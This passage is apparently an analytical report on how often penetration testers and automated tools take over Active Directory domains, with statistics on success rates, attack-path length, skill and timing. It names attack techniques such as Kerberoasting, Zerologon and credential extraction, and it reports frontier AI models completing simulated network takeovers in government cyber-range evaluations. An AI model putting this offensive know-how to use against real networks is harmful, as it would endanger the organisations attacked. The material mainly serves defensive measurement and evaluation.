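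The effect of the country is harder to isolate, because the testing firm, its methods and its clients all change with it. Some of Positive Technologies' clients clearly had poor defences. In 2019 Kerberoasting yielded logins at 61% of the firm's clients, and 30% still had the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, two years after Microsoft fixed it. Rapid7 doesn't publish directly comparable figures, so we can't conclude that its clients were better protected.

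Some evidence suggests that repeated testing helps, but it comes from external tests. In 2021–22, the only organisation to keep Positive Technologies' external testers out of its internal network was a bank that had been tested several times before and had fixed the problems found. Since 2015, the firm's totals for internal tests have included no organisation that stopped the testers.

The gap also appears in external tests, so it isn't specific to Active Directory. Positive Technologies got from the internet into the internal network in 92% of its external tests in 2018, while Rapid7 did so in about 21% of those in its 2019 report. Rapid7 gives cloud hosting as a main reason. Over 70% of the web applications it tested ran outside the client's own data centre, so a tester who broke into one often had no path to the internal network. A difference this large must come mostly from what clients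 asked the testers to attack and how the clients' systems were built. The same is likely true of internal tests, to a lesser degree.

Positive Technologies' rate is the better guide for a large company that lets testers go almost anywhere and asks them to take control of the domain. In the years it covers, the chance of success in such a test was probably above 90%. For an ordinary internal test with a limited scope and a week or two of testing, two-thirds to three-quarters is a more realistic estimate.

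### Results since 2023

Both series are fairly old. Rapid7's report on the year to June 2020 doesn't state a success rate in its text. If the 31 compromises in which administrator access led to sensitive data all came from its 55 or so internal tests, the rate was at least 56%. It may well have been higher, because the 31 exclude tests in which the tester became domain administrator but didn't find such data, or didn't answer the question.

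Positive Technologies' series runs to the end of 2023. Neither firm's series includes a success rate for tests in 2024, 2025 or 2026, though it is unclear whether either firm has stopped publishing them. Software defaults have changed since 2023, including the signing requirement in Windows 11, so the 100% rate for that year may not hold for a company that has upgraded all its machines.

Other firms also publish totals, but often for a different stage of the attack. The Russian website ec-rs.ru reports that the security company Solar found outdated software and weak passwords in over 60% of the infrastructures it tested from outside in 2024. Kaspersky (2018) reports that 73% of its successful breaches from outside in 2017 involved vulnerable web applications. Neither figure helps estimate how often testers who are already inside take over the domain.

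CISA's charts for fiscal 2021 and 2023 count successful techniques rather than organisations that lost control of their domain, so they can't provide an independent check. The closest substitute comes from the US Coast Guard, which, unlike the two firms, has no security products to sell. Cracked hashes led to domain administrator accounts in 89% of its assessments, so the share that reached domain administrator by any route was at least that high. The Coast Guard figure covers only about 18 assessments, though, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two-thirds to nearly 100%.

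## How often do automated testing tools reach it?

Automated tools reach domain administrator less often than human testers, at least in the figures their makers publish. Picus Security, which sells security-testing software, reached it in 40% of the environments it tested in 2024 and about 22% in 2025. Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, counted 3,293 domain compromises in 2024, or roughly one for every ten internal tests. Human testers took full control in at least two-thirds of their tests. Much of the gap comes from what the vendors count, and the rest probably comes from the tools.

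### How an automated test works

Suppose the furniture maker buys such a tool. Someone in IT installs it on the internal network, sets which machines it may attack and perhaps gives it an ordinary user's login. The software then works in a loop:

1. It looks for computers, services and accounts that it can reach.
2. It compares them with a library of known techniques and picks one that should work.
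3. It carries out the technique, within limits meant to keep the company's systems running.
4. It collects any passwords or hashes it has gained and tries them on other machines.
5. It starts again from its new position, until it reaches its goal or runs out of techniques.

In a case from *Proactive Cybersecurity Unleashed* (2024), Horizon3.ai's review of 2023, NodeZero had the password of an ordinary domain user who was also an administrator on one machine. It confirmed the password by logging in to the file-sharing service. It then gained control of the domain by exploiting a flaw in Windows' printing service that had been known since 2021.

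Picus's tool searches for the shortest attack paths to domain administrator and carries them out to prove they work. According to Picus Security's *Blue Report 2024* (2024), the tool typically extracts and cracks an ordinary user's password hash, then raises its privileges, moves to other machines and creates a domain administrator account.

Picus also sells attack simulation, which tries each technique separately. After simulating a password theft, the software records the result and stops, whereas a penetration test goes on to use the password. The two are easy to confuse, and the analyst firm Gartner now puts both in one product category, according to Picus Security's (2025) announcement that Gartner had listed it there.

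Simulations are also far more numerous. Picus's customers ran over 136 million in the first half of 2024 and over 338 million in the first half of 2026. Picus Security's *40% of Environments are Vulnerable to Full Take Over* (2024), the press release for the 2024 report, gives the 40% rate and then says the report is based on 136 million simulated attacks. The 40% comes from the penetration-testing product, so the 136 million isn't its sample size. Picus doesn't publish the number of penetration tests or environments.

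### What Picus's percentages measure

In the 2024 report, the tool became domain administrator in 24% of tests and at least once in 40% of environments. Picus explains the second figure as a share of organisations, although a large organisation could have several environments.

Coverage of the 2025 report blurs this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *Nearly half of enterprises tested had passwords cracked in Picus Security report* (2025) reports that domain administrator compromises fell from 24% to 19% and access to domain administrator accounts fell from 40% to 22%, as if these were two kinds of success. The 19% must be a share of tests and the 22% a share of environments, because the starting figures are the two from 2024. Picus's own press release for the 2025 report includes neither the 19% nor the 22%.

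The two rates also give a minimum for the average number of tests per environment. Each environment in the 40% had at least one successful test, so there were at least 40 successes for every 100 environments. Because 24% of all tests succeeded, those 100 environments had at least 40 / 0.24 = 167 tests, an average of 1.67 each. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of 1.16.

The more often an environment is tested, the more likely it is that at least one test succeeds. If each test had an independent 24% chance, two tests per environment would produce a takeover in 1 − 0.76², or 42%, of environments. With one test per environment and a 19% chance, the figure would be 19%. Real tests of the same network aren't independent, and the actual numbers of tests could be well above the minimums. Still, part of the fall from 40% to 22% may reflect fewer tests per environment. The success rate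 per test fell by only about a fifth, which is probably a better guide to how much the defences improved.

Even that improvement is uncertain without the sample sizes. A difference as large as that between 40% and 22% would arise by chance about one time in twenty with 50 environments in each year, but almost never with 500.

SiliconANGLE attributes the fall to better segmentation and stronger defences against movement between machines, and TechRound adds that customers had acted on earlier test results. This explanation fits Picus Security's (2025) finding that the share of environments where its software cracked at least one password hash rose from 25% to 46%. If the penetration tests cracked more passwords but reached domain administrator less often, something later in the attack path must have stopped them. But the customers or the tool may also have changed between the two years.

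*Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) gives no comparable rate for 2026. Its closest figure is from simulations, in which defences blocked 37% of the actions that Picus tried after gaining a login. The other 63% isn't the chance of taking over a domain, because an attack path needs several actions to work in sequence, and many of the simulated actions don't lead towards domain administrator.

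### What Horizon3.ai's counts imply

Customers of NodeZero, Horizon3.ai's automated testing tool, ran nearly 7,000 tests in 2022, nearly 30,000 in 2023 and over 50,000 in 2024. Horizon3.ai doesn't publish how often tests reach domain administrator, but *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025), its report on the 2024 tests, lists 3,293 domain compromises. Dividing these by 50,000 gives 6.6%.

That figure is too low for internal tests alone, because many of the 50,000 could not have taken over a domain. Horizon3.ai reports that its customers ran 6,342 operations in January 2025, of which 3,628 (57%) were internal penetration tests. Most of the others attacked from the internet, mapped networks or checked the strength of passwords. If the mix was the same in 2024, about 28,600 tests were internal, and there were 11.5 domain compromises per 100 internal tests. If the 50,000 already excludes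 the mapping and password checks, about 70% of the tests were internal and the rate is 9.4 per 100.

In both estimates, each compromise counts as a separate successful test. A test that took over three domains at one company may have added three to the total, so the share of internal tests that succeeded could be lower than either estimate.

The share of customers affected is harder to derive, because some customers may account for many compromises. *The Market Shifts to Autonomous Pentesting*, a Horizon3.ai press release, reports that over 3,000 customers had run 100,000 tests by February 2025. The domain compromises in 2024 therefore average about one per customer. If each affected customer had one compromise, nearly all customers were affected, but the share falls to about 11% if each had ten, which could happen if a customer owned several domains or ran the test again before fixing anything.

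Some of Horizon3.ai's other figures cover more than domain compromise, so they aren't success rates for reaching domain administrator. The company says a first test has a nearly 100% chance of finding critical vulnerabilities, exploitable weaknesses and data at risk. Of the nearly 765,000 "critical impacts" NodeZero achieved in 2024, over half were compromises of single machines and 0.4% were domain compromises.

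Horizon3.ai's *The State of Assumed Security* (April 2026) surveyed 750 security leaders and practitioners about their companies' practices. It didn't count domain compromises, so it can't be used to update the estimate.

Vonahi Security's published lists rank weaknesses but don't show how often its tests end in a takeover. In its 2024 report, each of the four ways of giving false answers to name lookups appeared in between 48% and 60.5% of its latest 3,000 tests, and reused local administrator passwords appeared in 4.2%. These percentages can't be read as takeover rates. A false answer may capture a login that nobody can crack or relay. Vonahi's tool confirms password reuse only after it has compromised a local administrator account, so the 4.2% could mean that companies rarely reuse these passwords or that the tool rarely compromises such an account.

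### Ten customers and 49 tests

Suppose a vendor has ten customers. Nine run one test each, and the tool takes over the domain at five of them. The tenth is the furniture maker, which loses its domain in its first test, fixes the flaws and runs 39 more tests to check that they stay fixed. The tool doesn't take over the domain in any of those 39 tests.

The tool has taken over a domain at six of ten organisations (60%) and in six of 49 tests (12%). The rate per organisation, which is five times the rate per test, is the better estimate of the chance that a company would lose its domain in a first test.

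If the furniture maker instead fixes nothing and loses its domain in all 40 tests, the rate per test rises to 45 out of 49, or 92%, while the rate per organisation is still 60%. One customer that runs many tests can therefore raise or lower the rate per test a great deal.

NodeZero's customers retest often. In 2024 the median gap between tests was six days. The licence encourages this because customers pay per computer, not per test. At the 2023 price of $50 a year per computer, the furniture maker could test its 300 laptops and 40 servers as often as it liked for $17,000.

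Human testing firms mostly test a client once a year or less, so their rates per test and per organisation are closer together than those of automated tools. The fairest automated figure to compare with theirs would be the share of organisations where the tool reaches domain administrator in the first test. Neither Picus nor Horizon3.ai publishes this, and the nearest substitute is Picus's rate per environment.

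| Tool and period | Published result | Basis | How the software chose its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picus, January–June 2024 | 24% | Tests | An "AI-powered algorithm" that finds short attack paths; no sign of a language model |
| Picus, January–June 2024 | 40% | Environments with at least one success | As above |
| Picus, January–June 2025 | 19% and 22% | Apparently tests and environments | Not described in SiliconANGLE's coverage |
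| NodeZero, 2024 | 3,293 domain compromises | Over 50,000 tests of all kinds | "Autonomous"; no mention of language models |
| Vonahi, 2024 report | Shares of weaknesses only | Latest 3,000 tests | "Automated"; no sign of a language model |

The vendors use "AI" and "autonomous" loosely, and they don't describe their tools in enough detail to show exactly how each one selected its actions. Ordinary algorithms are good at finding a short path through a map of machines and accounts, so this doesn't require a language model.

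Picus Security (2026) announced in November that groups of AI agents now run its attacks, although the fully agentic mode was still in early access, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls*. Picus's rates for 2024 and 2025 predate this launch and may be a poor guide to what the new version can do.

### Why tools score below human testers

The best-documented reason is that customers fix what the tools find. Horizon3.ai counted 28,866 cases in 2024 in which NodeZero extracted stored logins from a machine, and later tests confirmed that customers had fixed 95% of them. In May 2024, NodeZero took over a domain in its first internal test of one customer, a supplier of materials to the aerospace and medical industries. In the follow-up test, compromised machines fell from 84 to 13 and compromised logins from 893 to 225. Horizon3.ai doesn't say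 whether NodeZero took over the domain again.

Most companies do not behave like this. *Horizon3.ai Research Reveals Growing Divide Between Security Leaders and Practitioners* (2026) reports that only 30% of surveyed organisations test their systems after patching to confirm that the risk is gone. NodeZero's rate per test therefore probably understates how often it would succeed at a company that had never used it.

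Fixing flaws explains less of Picus's result. An environment counts toward the 40% after one successful test, even if every later test fails. Only repairs made before January 2024 could have lowered that figure, and Picus doesn't report how many of its customers had used the tool before then.

Customers also run internal tests from several starting positions, which affects the success rate. Moravian University uses four scenarios, one starting in the middle of the network with full access and the others among different user groups. If only the first reached domain administrator, the university would add one success and three failures to the total, whereas a human team that tried all four positions in one visit would report one success. Positive Technologies also excludes human tests with tight restrictions, and neither vendor describes a similar filter.

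Some automated testing tools have safety limits. Vonahi Security's tool ran only exploits "deemed safe", according to a sample client report, and Picus's new product lets customers restrict destructive actions and stop a test at any time. Horizon3.ai calls all 225,000 tests that NodeZero had completed by March 2026 "production-safe" in *Horizon3.ai's NodeZero, the World's Most Experienced AI Hacker, Drives 102% ARR Growth*.

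It is unknown how many takeovers these limits prevent. Human testers also hold back, as Rapid7's did when an exploit had a 50% chance of crashing a server. And NodeZero isn't especially restricted. At one partner company in 2023, it exploited EternalBlue repeatedly, which led to 1,060 recorded machine compromises.

The remaining explanation, that the tools have fewer techniques and adapt less well than people, is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. NodeZero exploited a large number of known software flaws in 2024 (229), but Rapid7's tester at the hospital group had to improvise a fake wireless network. An automated tool of that period would probably have stopped at the wireless password. Positive Technologies found a simple way to become domain administrator at 61% of the companies it tested in 2019, and its testers also took over the other 39%. A tool that could follow only simple paths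 would have failed at that 39%.

The Hacker News, promoting a webinar with Picus, says a tool may stop finding anything new in repeat tests because the company has fixed the obvious holes or because the tool has reached the limit of what it can detect. The customer can't tell which from the results alone.

Automated tools sometimes find more than an earlier penetration test did. F12.net, an IT services company, had just finished a penetration test that found nothing critical when it first ran NodeZero. The tool found a system that nobody had fully configured, compromised it, moved through the network and took over the whole domain. Horizon3.ai chose this story for its own report, and F12.net's technology chief doesn't say who carried out the earlier test or what it covered. The case still shows that a network can pass one test and have an attack path that software can find without a person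 choosing the steps.

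## How many steps does it take, and how much skill?

Positive Technologies' testers took six steps on average to become domain administrator in 2019, and about eleven in 2023. Both averages overstate how many steps an attacker needs at many companies. In the firm's 2021–22 tests, more than half of the companies had an attack path of only one or two steps. An attacker with basic knowledge and public tools could have taken over the domain at the same share of companies.

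### What counts as a step

Positive Technologies defines a step as an action that gives the attacker data or privileges needed to go further. Cracking the clerk's password at the furniture maker is a step, because the tester can then log in as the clerk. A step count covers only the route that worked, so it excludes wrong password guesses and time spent on servers that turned out to be no use.

In its report on 2019, Positive Technologies adds that the number of steps usually equals the number of vulnerabilities an attacker must exploit one after another. That rule is hard to apply because almost half of the testers' actions that year (47%) were things a user or administrator might legitimately do, such as creating an account or querying a domain controller. Counting all of these actions as steps gives roughly twice as many steps as counting none.

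The number of steps in an attack depends on what is counted. In one attack path from 2021–22, the testers obtained four service accounts by Kerberoasting, then used two related flaws that let an ordinary computer account pass for a domain controller. Positive Technologies' diagram of the attack contains seven actions, but counting vulnerabilities would give about three (the weak passwords and the two flaws).

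The rise from six to eleven steps isn't good evidence that networks became harder to take over. The tests in the 2019 sample started inside the network, whereas the 2023 average also includes the steps needed to get in from the internet. Getting in took an average of four steps in the 2023 external tests, which leaves roughly seven for the rest, though the two averages don't cover exactly the same companies. The firm reports an average of nine for 2021–22 but doesn't say whether that includes getting in.

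The averages also depend on how many paths the testers look for. In 2023 they found about two per project, and the firm averaged over all of them. If testers find a short path, then keep looking and find a longer one, the average rises, although the company is no safer.

### The shortest path

Suppose testers at the furniture maker find one path of two steps and another of sixteen. The average is nine, but an attacker needs only the first. For this reason Positive Technologies takes the shortest path in each project when it works out the minimum number of steps to control a domain controller. Its results for 2021–22 were:

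| Steps in the shortest path | Share of organisations | Number, if there were 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 |
| 2 | 43% | 12 |
| 3 to 6 | 32% | 9 |
| 7 or more | 11% | 3 |

At the median organisation, the shortest path to domain administrator took two steps. Even if all nine organisations in the third row had needed six steps, and the last three had needed fifteen each, the shortest paths would average only 4.5 steps. The average of nine steps for the same tests must therefore describe something longer than the shortest paths.

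When the path to domain administrator takes only one step, such as exploiting Zerologon on an unpatched domain controller, the company has no later step at which to stop the attack.

In one case from 2021–22, an attacker could get from the internet to an internal server by guessing an employee's password. From that server, the attacker could get a list of the domain's users and try common passwords on them, and the accounts this opened included a domain administrator's. Positive Technologies counts getting from the server to that account as two steps, but its diagram of the whole attack, including getting in and what the attacker could do afterwards, lists ten techniques.

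A low step count means that a takeover can be quick for someone who already knows the path, but an attacker doesn't know in advance which path is shortest or whether a short one exists. The same testers who found many one- and two-step paths usually needed five days to get the highest privileges. Most of that time must have gone on searching, failed attempts and longer routes.

For the defender, the number of paths matters as well as their length. One organisation in the 2021–22 sample had five separate low-complexity paths to domain administrator. Closing four of them would have lengthened an attacker's search, but the domain would still have been easy to take over.

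### One attack, three counts

Other organisations count steps differently, so the same attack can have several times as many steps under one rule as under another. Suppose a tester has a network connection at the furniture maker but no account. She captures and cracks the clerk's login, finds that the clerk is an administrator on an old print server, and extracts a domain administrator's login from that server's memory. The table shows how many steps this attack has when counted by new privileges gained, tactics used or tasks completed.

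| What the tester does | New privilege | Tactic used for the first time | Task milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the computers on the local network | | Discovery | 1 |
| Captures a value from the clerk's login | | Credential access | 2 |
| Cracks it and gets the clerk's password | Clerk's account | | 3 |
| Learns that the clerk is an administrator on the print server | | | 4 |
| Logs in to the print server | | Lateral movement | 5 |
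| Extracts the domain administrator's login | Domain administrator | | 6 |
| Uses it to log in to a domain controller | | Privilege escalation | 7 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Positive Technologies' rule covers data as well as privileges, so its testers could reasonably arrive at almost any number from two to seven.

CISA built a sample attack path of "eleven successive tactics or steps", based loosely on its 112 assessments from fiscal 2021. The tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by purpose. The match with Positive Technologies' eleven is a coincidence. CISA's path runs from getting into the network to copying data out of it, and some of its tactics, such as avoiding detection, bring the attacker no closer to domain administrator.

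CISA's figure of eleven tactics is also an illustration rather than an average, and the agency notes that not all attacks follow it. Counting different tactics doesn't measure an attack's length very well, because the catalogue has only 14 and repeats don't add to the total. An attacker who steals twenty logins on twenty machines is counted as using credential access once.

People who build cyber ranges for AI models tend to count tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Dividing the attack this finely lets the institute measure how far a model got in a failed attempt.

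This range is not necessarily three times as long as the average path in a real company, because a milestone is not the same unit as a new privilege. At the furniture maker, seven milestones corresponded to two new privileges. At that ratio, the range's 32 milestones would correspond to about nine new privileges, but its ratio could be quite different. Both attacks would have to be counted by the same rule to tell which is longer.

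### How much skill "simple" means

In 2019, Positive Technologies found at least one simple way to become domain administrator at 61% of companies. In 2021–22, the easiest path had low complexity at 57% of companies, medium at 36% and high at 7%. In 2023, the low-complexity share fell to 38% and the medium share rose to 50%, leaving about 12% for high. If the 2023 sample had 16 companies, these shares correspond to six, eight and two companies.

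The firm calls a path simple if a person could follow it with basic knowledge of attacking computer systems, publicly available exploits (ready-made programs that use known flaws) and automated software. The firm grades paths by the skill the attack requires and the number of actions.

The firm's own specialists judge both, and its reports don't explain where low complexity ends and medium begins. The specialists also rate a path after they have found it. Following the path may take only basic knowledge, but finding it among hundreds of machines and thousands of permissions takes more. Software can do part of the searching. In 2019 the testers used a program that maps which accounts have access to which machines and shows the most efficient route.

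Positive Technologies writes that more steps don't always mean greater complexity, and that internal attack paths tend to be long because the attacker has to move from machine to machine in search of a domain administrator's account. An attacker who can make one such move can often repeat it. A single step can also be very hard, for instance if it requires finding a previously unknown flaw. The testers found two such flaws in 2019.

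The fall from 61% to 38% may not be real. With samples of 23 and 16 companies, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Positive Technologies also gives a conflicting figure in the summary of its 2023 report, of close to 63% for the share of organisations that a low-skilled insider could take over. If that figure is right, the share did not fall after 2019.

The two figures may measure slightly different things. There is a similar discrepancy in the 2021–22 report, where the summary puts the share of organisations that low-skilled attackers could get into from the internet at 84%, although the firm found low-complexity paths in at only 53%. The firm may think such attackers could also manage some of the paths it grades as medium. The 38% is probably the safer figure for 2023, since it appears next to the firm's definition of a simple path, but a beginner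 might well be able to take over a larger share of companies.

The grades also depend on what software was available at the time. Antipov (2026), in *УЦСБ*, reports that 94% of a Russian security firm's penetration tests ended with full control of the tested company's network, and that AI has made attacks much easier to carry out. A beginner could follow a path that needed a specialist in 2023 if an AI model supplies the missing knowledge. That path would then deserve a lower grade, even though the network hadn't changed.

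### Does a longer path fail more often?

Long attacks seem fragile because a failure at any step can end them. If an attacker must complete every step, gets one try at each and has a 95% chance of success each time, the chance of finishing a six-step attack is 0.95⁶, or 74%. It falls to 57% for eleven steps and 19% for 32.

Human testers do much better than this. If each of the 23 internal tests in 2019 had a 74% chance of success, the probability that all 23 would succeed was about 1 in 1,200. Positive Technologies chose which tests to include, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The calculation also leaves out that any competent attacker will try again and try other methods when an attempt fails.

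If the attacker can try a step twice, with a 95% chance of success each time, both tries fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The second try therefore raises the chance of completing the step from 95% to 99.75%.

| Tries at each step | 6 steps | 11 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 57% | 19% |
| Two | 99% | 97% | 92% |

An unreliable attacker can complete a long path by retrying failed steps. If each try has an 80% chance of success, an attacker with one try at each of 32 steps would complete the path less than one time in a thousand. With up to three tries at each step, the attacker would complete it 77% of the time.

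Having more than one path to choose from also helps an attacker. Suppose a company has two eleven-step paths, and each path has a 57% chance of success. If the paths have nothing in common, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.43², or about 81%. Usually they overlap, because both may depend on the same first account. If they share their first six steps and then divide, the chance is 70%. An attacker who finds a two-step path succeeds 90% of the time with one try at each step.

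Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack on the institute's 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard, these results would require success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, including any retries. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the share of attacks that succeed.

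The steps were probably not equally hard, though. The first version completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If the steps had been equally hard, the failed attempts would have ended after about 12 on average. Ten attempts is a small sample, but this suggests that the model passed most steps reliably and got stuck at a few difficult ones. An attacker who is good at those difficult steps could complete a long path almost as often as a short one.

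More recent models recover from mistakes better. The security company Irregular tests models on whole attacks in which they have to plan, adapt and carry on after something fails. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on these attacks rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12 runs on a harder range from the British institute, AISI. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's builders had planted no attack path, and the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test.

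The retry calculations hold only if a second try is as likely to work as the first and adds no risk, which is not always the case. If a domain controller is patched against Zerologon, that attack will fail however often the tester repeats it, and she needs another path. Wrong passwords can lock an account. Each attempt gives the company's security staff another chance to notice, and if they disconnect her machine, she loses her position on every path.

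## How long does it take?

A tester who starts inside a company's network usually needs a few days to become domain administrator, but only minutes on the weakest networks. In the latest figures from the security company Sophos, criminals first try to attack Active Directory a median of 3.4 hours after breaking in. That attempt may fail, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the time testers take to gain control of the domain.

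### The published times

Most of the published times for human testers come from Positive Technologies. In 2019 its testers usually took about three days and never more than five, and one network reportedly took them ten minutes. In 2021–22 the average was five days and the fastest took one hour. In 2023 one test took 6.5 hours and the others took between one and seven days.

These times don't include getting in from the internet. Positive Technologies reports that its external testers took an average of five days and four hours to do that in 2021–22, and ten days in 2023. Adding the external and internal averages for 2021–22 gives about ten days from the internet to full domain control, although the two averages cover partly different companies. At one organisation, the testers had already compromised a domain administrator's account during the external test, so there was almost no internal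 time to measure.

The published times for automated tools are single cases that the vendor chose, and no vendor seems to publish an average. *Healthcare Staffing Organization Puts Cybersecurity Best Practices in Place with NodeZero*, a Horizon3.ai case study, reports that NodeZero became domain administrator in 17 minutes on a network of roughly 900 to 1,200 machines, through an overlooked machine that shared a password. At F12.net, the IT company whose earlier penetration test had found nothing critical, NodeZero took "a few hours" to find the badly configured system that led to the whole domain.

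| Tests | Time | Kind of figure | Where the clock starts | At eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies, 2019 | About 3 days, at most 5 | Usual time and maximum | Inside the network, as an ordinary employee or a visitor | 24 hours, at most 40 |
| Positive Technologies, 2019 | 10 minutes | Single record | As above | – |
| Positive Technologies, 2021–22 | 5 days | Average | Network connection | 40 hours |
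| Positive Technologies, 2021–22 | 1 hour | Single record | As above | – |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | 1 to 7 days | Range, without the fastest test | Apparently the start of the internal test | 8 to 56 hours |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | 6.5 hours | Single record | Start of the internal test | – |
| NodeZero, healthcare staffing company | 17 minutes | Single case | Apparently the start of the automated test | – |
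| NodeZero, F12.net | A few hours to find the first weak system; total not given | Single case | Start of the automated test | – |

The fastest times depend more on the network than on the attacker. The human record is ten minutes and the tool's is 17, and in both cases a login with high privileges was probably available close to where the attack began. The rise in the fastest time from ten minutes to 6.5 hours does not show that networks became harder to take over. The three samples contain about 67 tests, 23 of them from 2019, so even if nothing had changed between the years, the fastest test would have had about a one-in-three chance of being from 2019.

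The rise from three days to five may reflect different starting positions rather than a real change. Some of the 2019 testers started with an ordinary employee's privileges, while the 2021–22 testers started with only a network connection and had to obtain an account first.

Two other estimates for human testers fall in the same range. SecurityWeek (2024) reports that the red teams of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, typically achieve their objectives in five to seven days. Those objectives need not include domain administrator, and red teams often start from outside. *Most hackers need 5 hours or less to break into enterprise environments* describes a survey of over 300 ethical hackers by SANS and the security firm Bishop Fox. On average, they estimated five hours for each stage of an attack, including raising their privileges, and less than 24 hours for the whole attack. Since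 24 hours of work is three working days, the gap between this estimate and the times of Positive Technologies' testers is smaller than it looks. The hackers were also judging their own speed, and the five hours in the title exclude the search for a weakness, which can take longer than the break-in.

### What the clock measures

Suppose a tester plugs in at the furniture maker at nine on Monday morning and works until five each day. She gets the clerk's login at eleven on Tuesday and becomes domain administrator at three on Thursday afternoon. She delivers her report at five on Friday of the following week. Her test has at least six different lengths:

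| Clock runs | Working hours | Hours on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| From the clerk's login to domain administrator | 20 | 52 |
| From the start of the test to domain administrator | 30 | 78 |
| From the start of the test to the report | 80 | 272 |

Positive Technologies measures the time from the start of the internal test, at least for the 2023 record, until the tester gains the highest domain privileges. It doesn't say whether its days are working days or calendar days. Seven working days are 56 hours of work, but seven calendar days are only 40 if the tester takes the weekend off. The average of "five days and four hours" could likewise mean 44 working hours or 124 elapsed hours. The conversion at eight hours a day assumes working days, which is reasonable because testers mostly work office hours.

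The total working time also depends on the number of testers. Two testers who take five days work 80 hours between them, but Positive Technologies doesn't publish the size of its teams. Rapid7 counts contracted hours instead, and its 2019 average was about 80. It also says the busiest testers rarely complete more than about 20 engagements a year. At 80 hours each, that is 1,600 hours, roughly one person's working year, so an average contract probably covers one tester for two weeks.

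Vendors of automated tools sometimes compare times that cover different work. Horizon3.ai's *Proactive Cybersecurity Unleashed* states that a traditional test of 300 machines can take eight weeks or more, whereas NodeZero gives results within hours. The eight weeks include procurement, planning and reporting, which may matter to a customer waiting for results but don't delay an intruder. The comparison relevant to an attack is between the tool's hours and the few days that human testers take to reach domain administrator.

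### What the end of a contract hides

If a tester's contract ends before she becomes domain administrator, there is no record of how long it would have taken her. If a firm averages only the successful tests, it leaves out the slowest ones and the average is too low.

Suppose a firm tests ten companies. With unlimited time, its testers would need 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 16 working days to take over the domains, an average of six days. The firm will publish a different average depending on how much time its clients buy:

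| Contract | Successful tests | Average time of the successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days (40 hours) | 6 of 10 | 3 days |
| 10 days (80 hours) | 8 of 10 | 4 days |
| 20 days (160 hours) | 10 of 10 | 6 days |

The networks and testers are the same in every row, but a reader who saw only the last column might think the testers with five-day contracts were twice as fast.

Testers who improve can even look slower. If they learn to take over the 12-day network in nine days, a ten-day contract produces nine successes, and the average time for successful tests rises from 4 days to 4.6. A median that includes the failures avoids this problem, as long as more than half of the tests succeed. The firm ranks all ten tests from fastest to slowest, with the failures last, and takes the middle. In this example the median is 4.5 days under all three contracts.

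The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for Rapid7, whose 2019 report has no average time to domain administrator. Its testers reached domain administrator in about 76% of internal tests before their time ran out. The average contract was 80 hours, so the median time across all those tests, including the failures, was probably below 80 hours. In the tests that failed, the testers might have needed one more day or might never have succeeded.

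Positive Technologies reports success in every internal test it counted, so its average times don't omit any failed tests from that sample. The averages could still be too low if the firm left out projects that ran out of time. It doesn't publish how long its contracts last, and the five-day maximum in 2019 might partly reflect how long clients let the testers work.

### How soon real intruders go after Active Directory

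Sophos investigates break-ins at companies that call for help and at customers whose networks it already monitors. In the latest data, 84% of these organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and manufacturing was the most common sector.

Sophos first published a "time-to-AD" in 2023. *Time keeps on slippin' slippin' slippin'* (Shier, 2023) describes it as the time attackers took to move to the victim's Active Directory servers. The median was about 16 hours. It was 11 hours for cases from 2024 (Sophos, 2025) and 3.4 hours for cases from November 2024 to October 2025 (Sophos, *Nowhere, man*, 2026).

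| Cases from | Cases in the report | Median time | Where the clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 80 | 16 hours | Move to an Active Directory server |
| 2024 | Over 400 | 11 hours | "First (often successful) attempt" to breach Active Directory |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 661 | 3.4 hours | Attempt to go after Active Directory |

The two recent figures measure the time until attackers attempt to reach the AD server, although Sophos isn't consistent about this. The Japanese edition of the full 2025 report, Sophos' *2025 年版ソフォスアクティブアドバーサリーレポート* (2025), describes the 11 hours as the time until attackers reach the server. The press release for the later report, Sophos (2026), also says attackers need 3.4 hours "to get to the AD server", but the report itself refers to attempts, which is the safer wording to follow.

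A successful attempt doesn't necessarily make the intruder a domain administrator. If the tester at the furniture maker had tried the clerk's login on a domain controller as soon as she got it, Sophos would have stopped counting at eleven on Tuesday, 26 hours after she plugged in. She became domain administrator 52 hours after that.

The 3.4-hour figure may also be based on far fewer than 661 cases. Sophos selected 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 alone, but it could establish exactly when an attack began for only 321 attacks between January 2023 and October 2025. Missing logs are a common reason for such gaps, and they affected 47% of its cases in 2024.

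The cut-off effect also applies to these medians. About 70% of the recent cases come from customers that Sophos monitors, where the median time from the start of an attack to its detection was two days. If Sophos removes a slow intruder before he tries to reach Active Directory, his time isn't counted, just as a tester's isn't if the contract ends first. This could account for some of the fall from 16 hours to 11, because the 2023 figure didn't include monitored customers. It doesn't explain the fall from 11 hours to 3.4 well, since the monitored share was about the same in both years. Part of that fall may come from a change in the victims, because the later data include cases from Secureworks, which Sophos bought in 2025.

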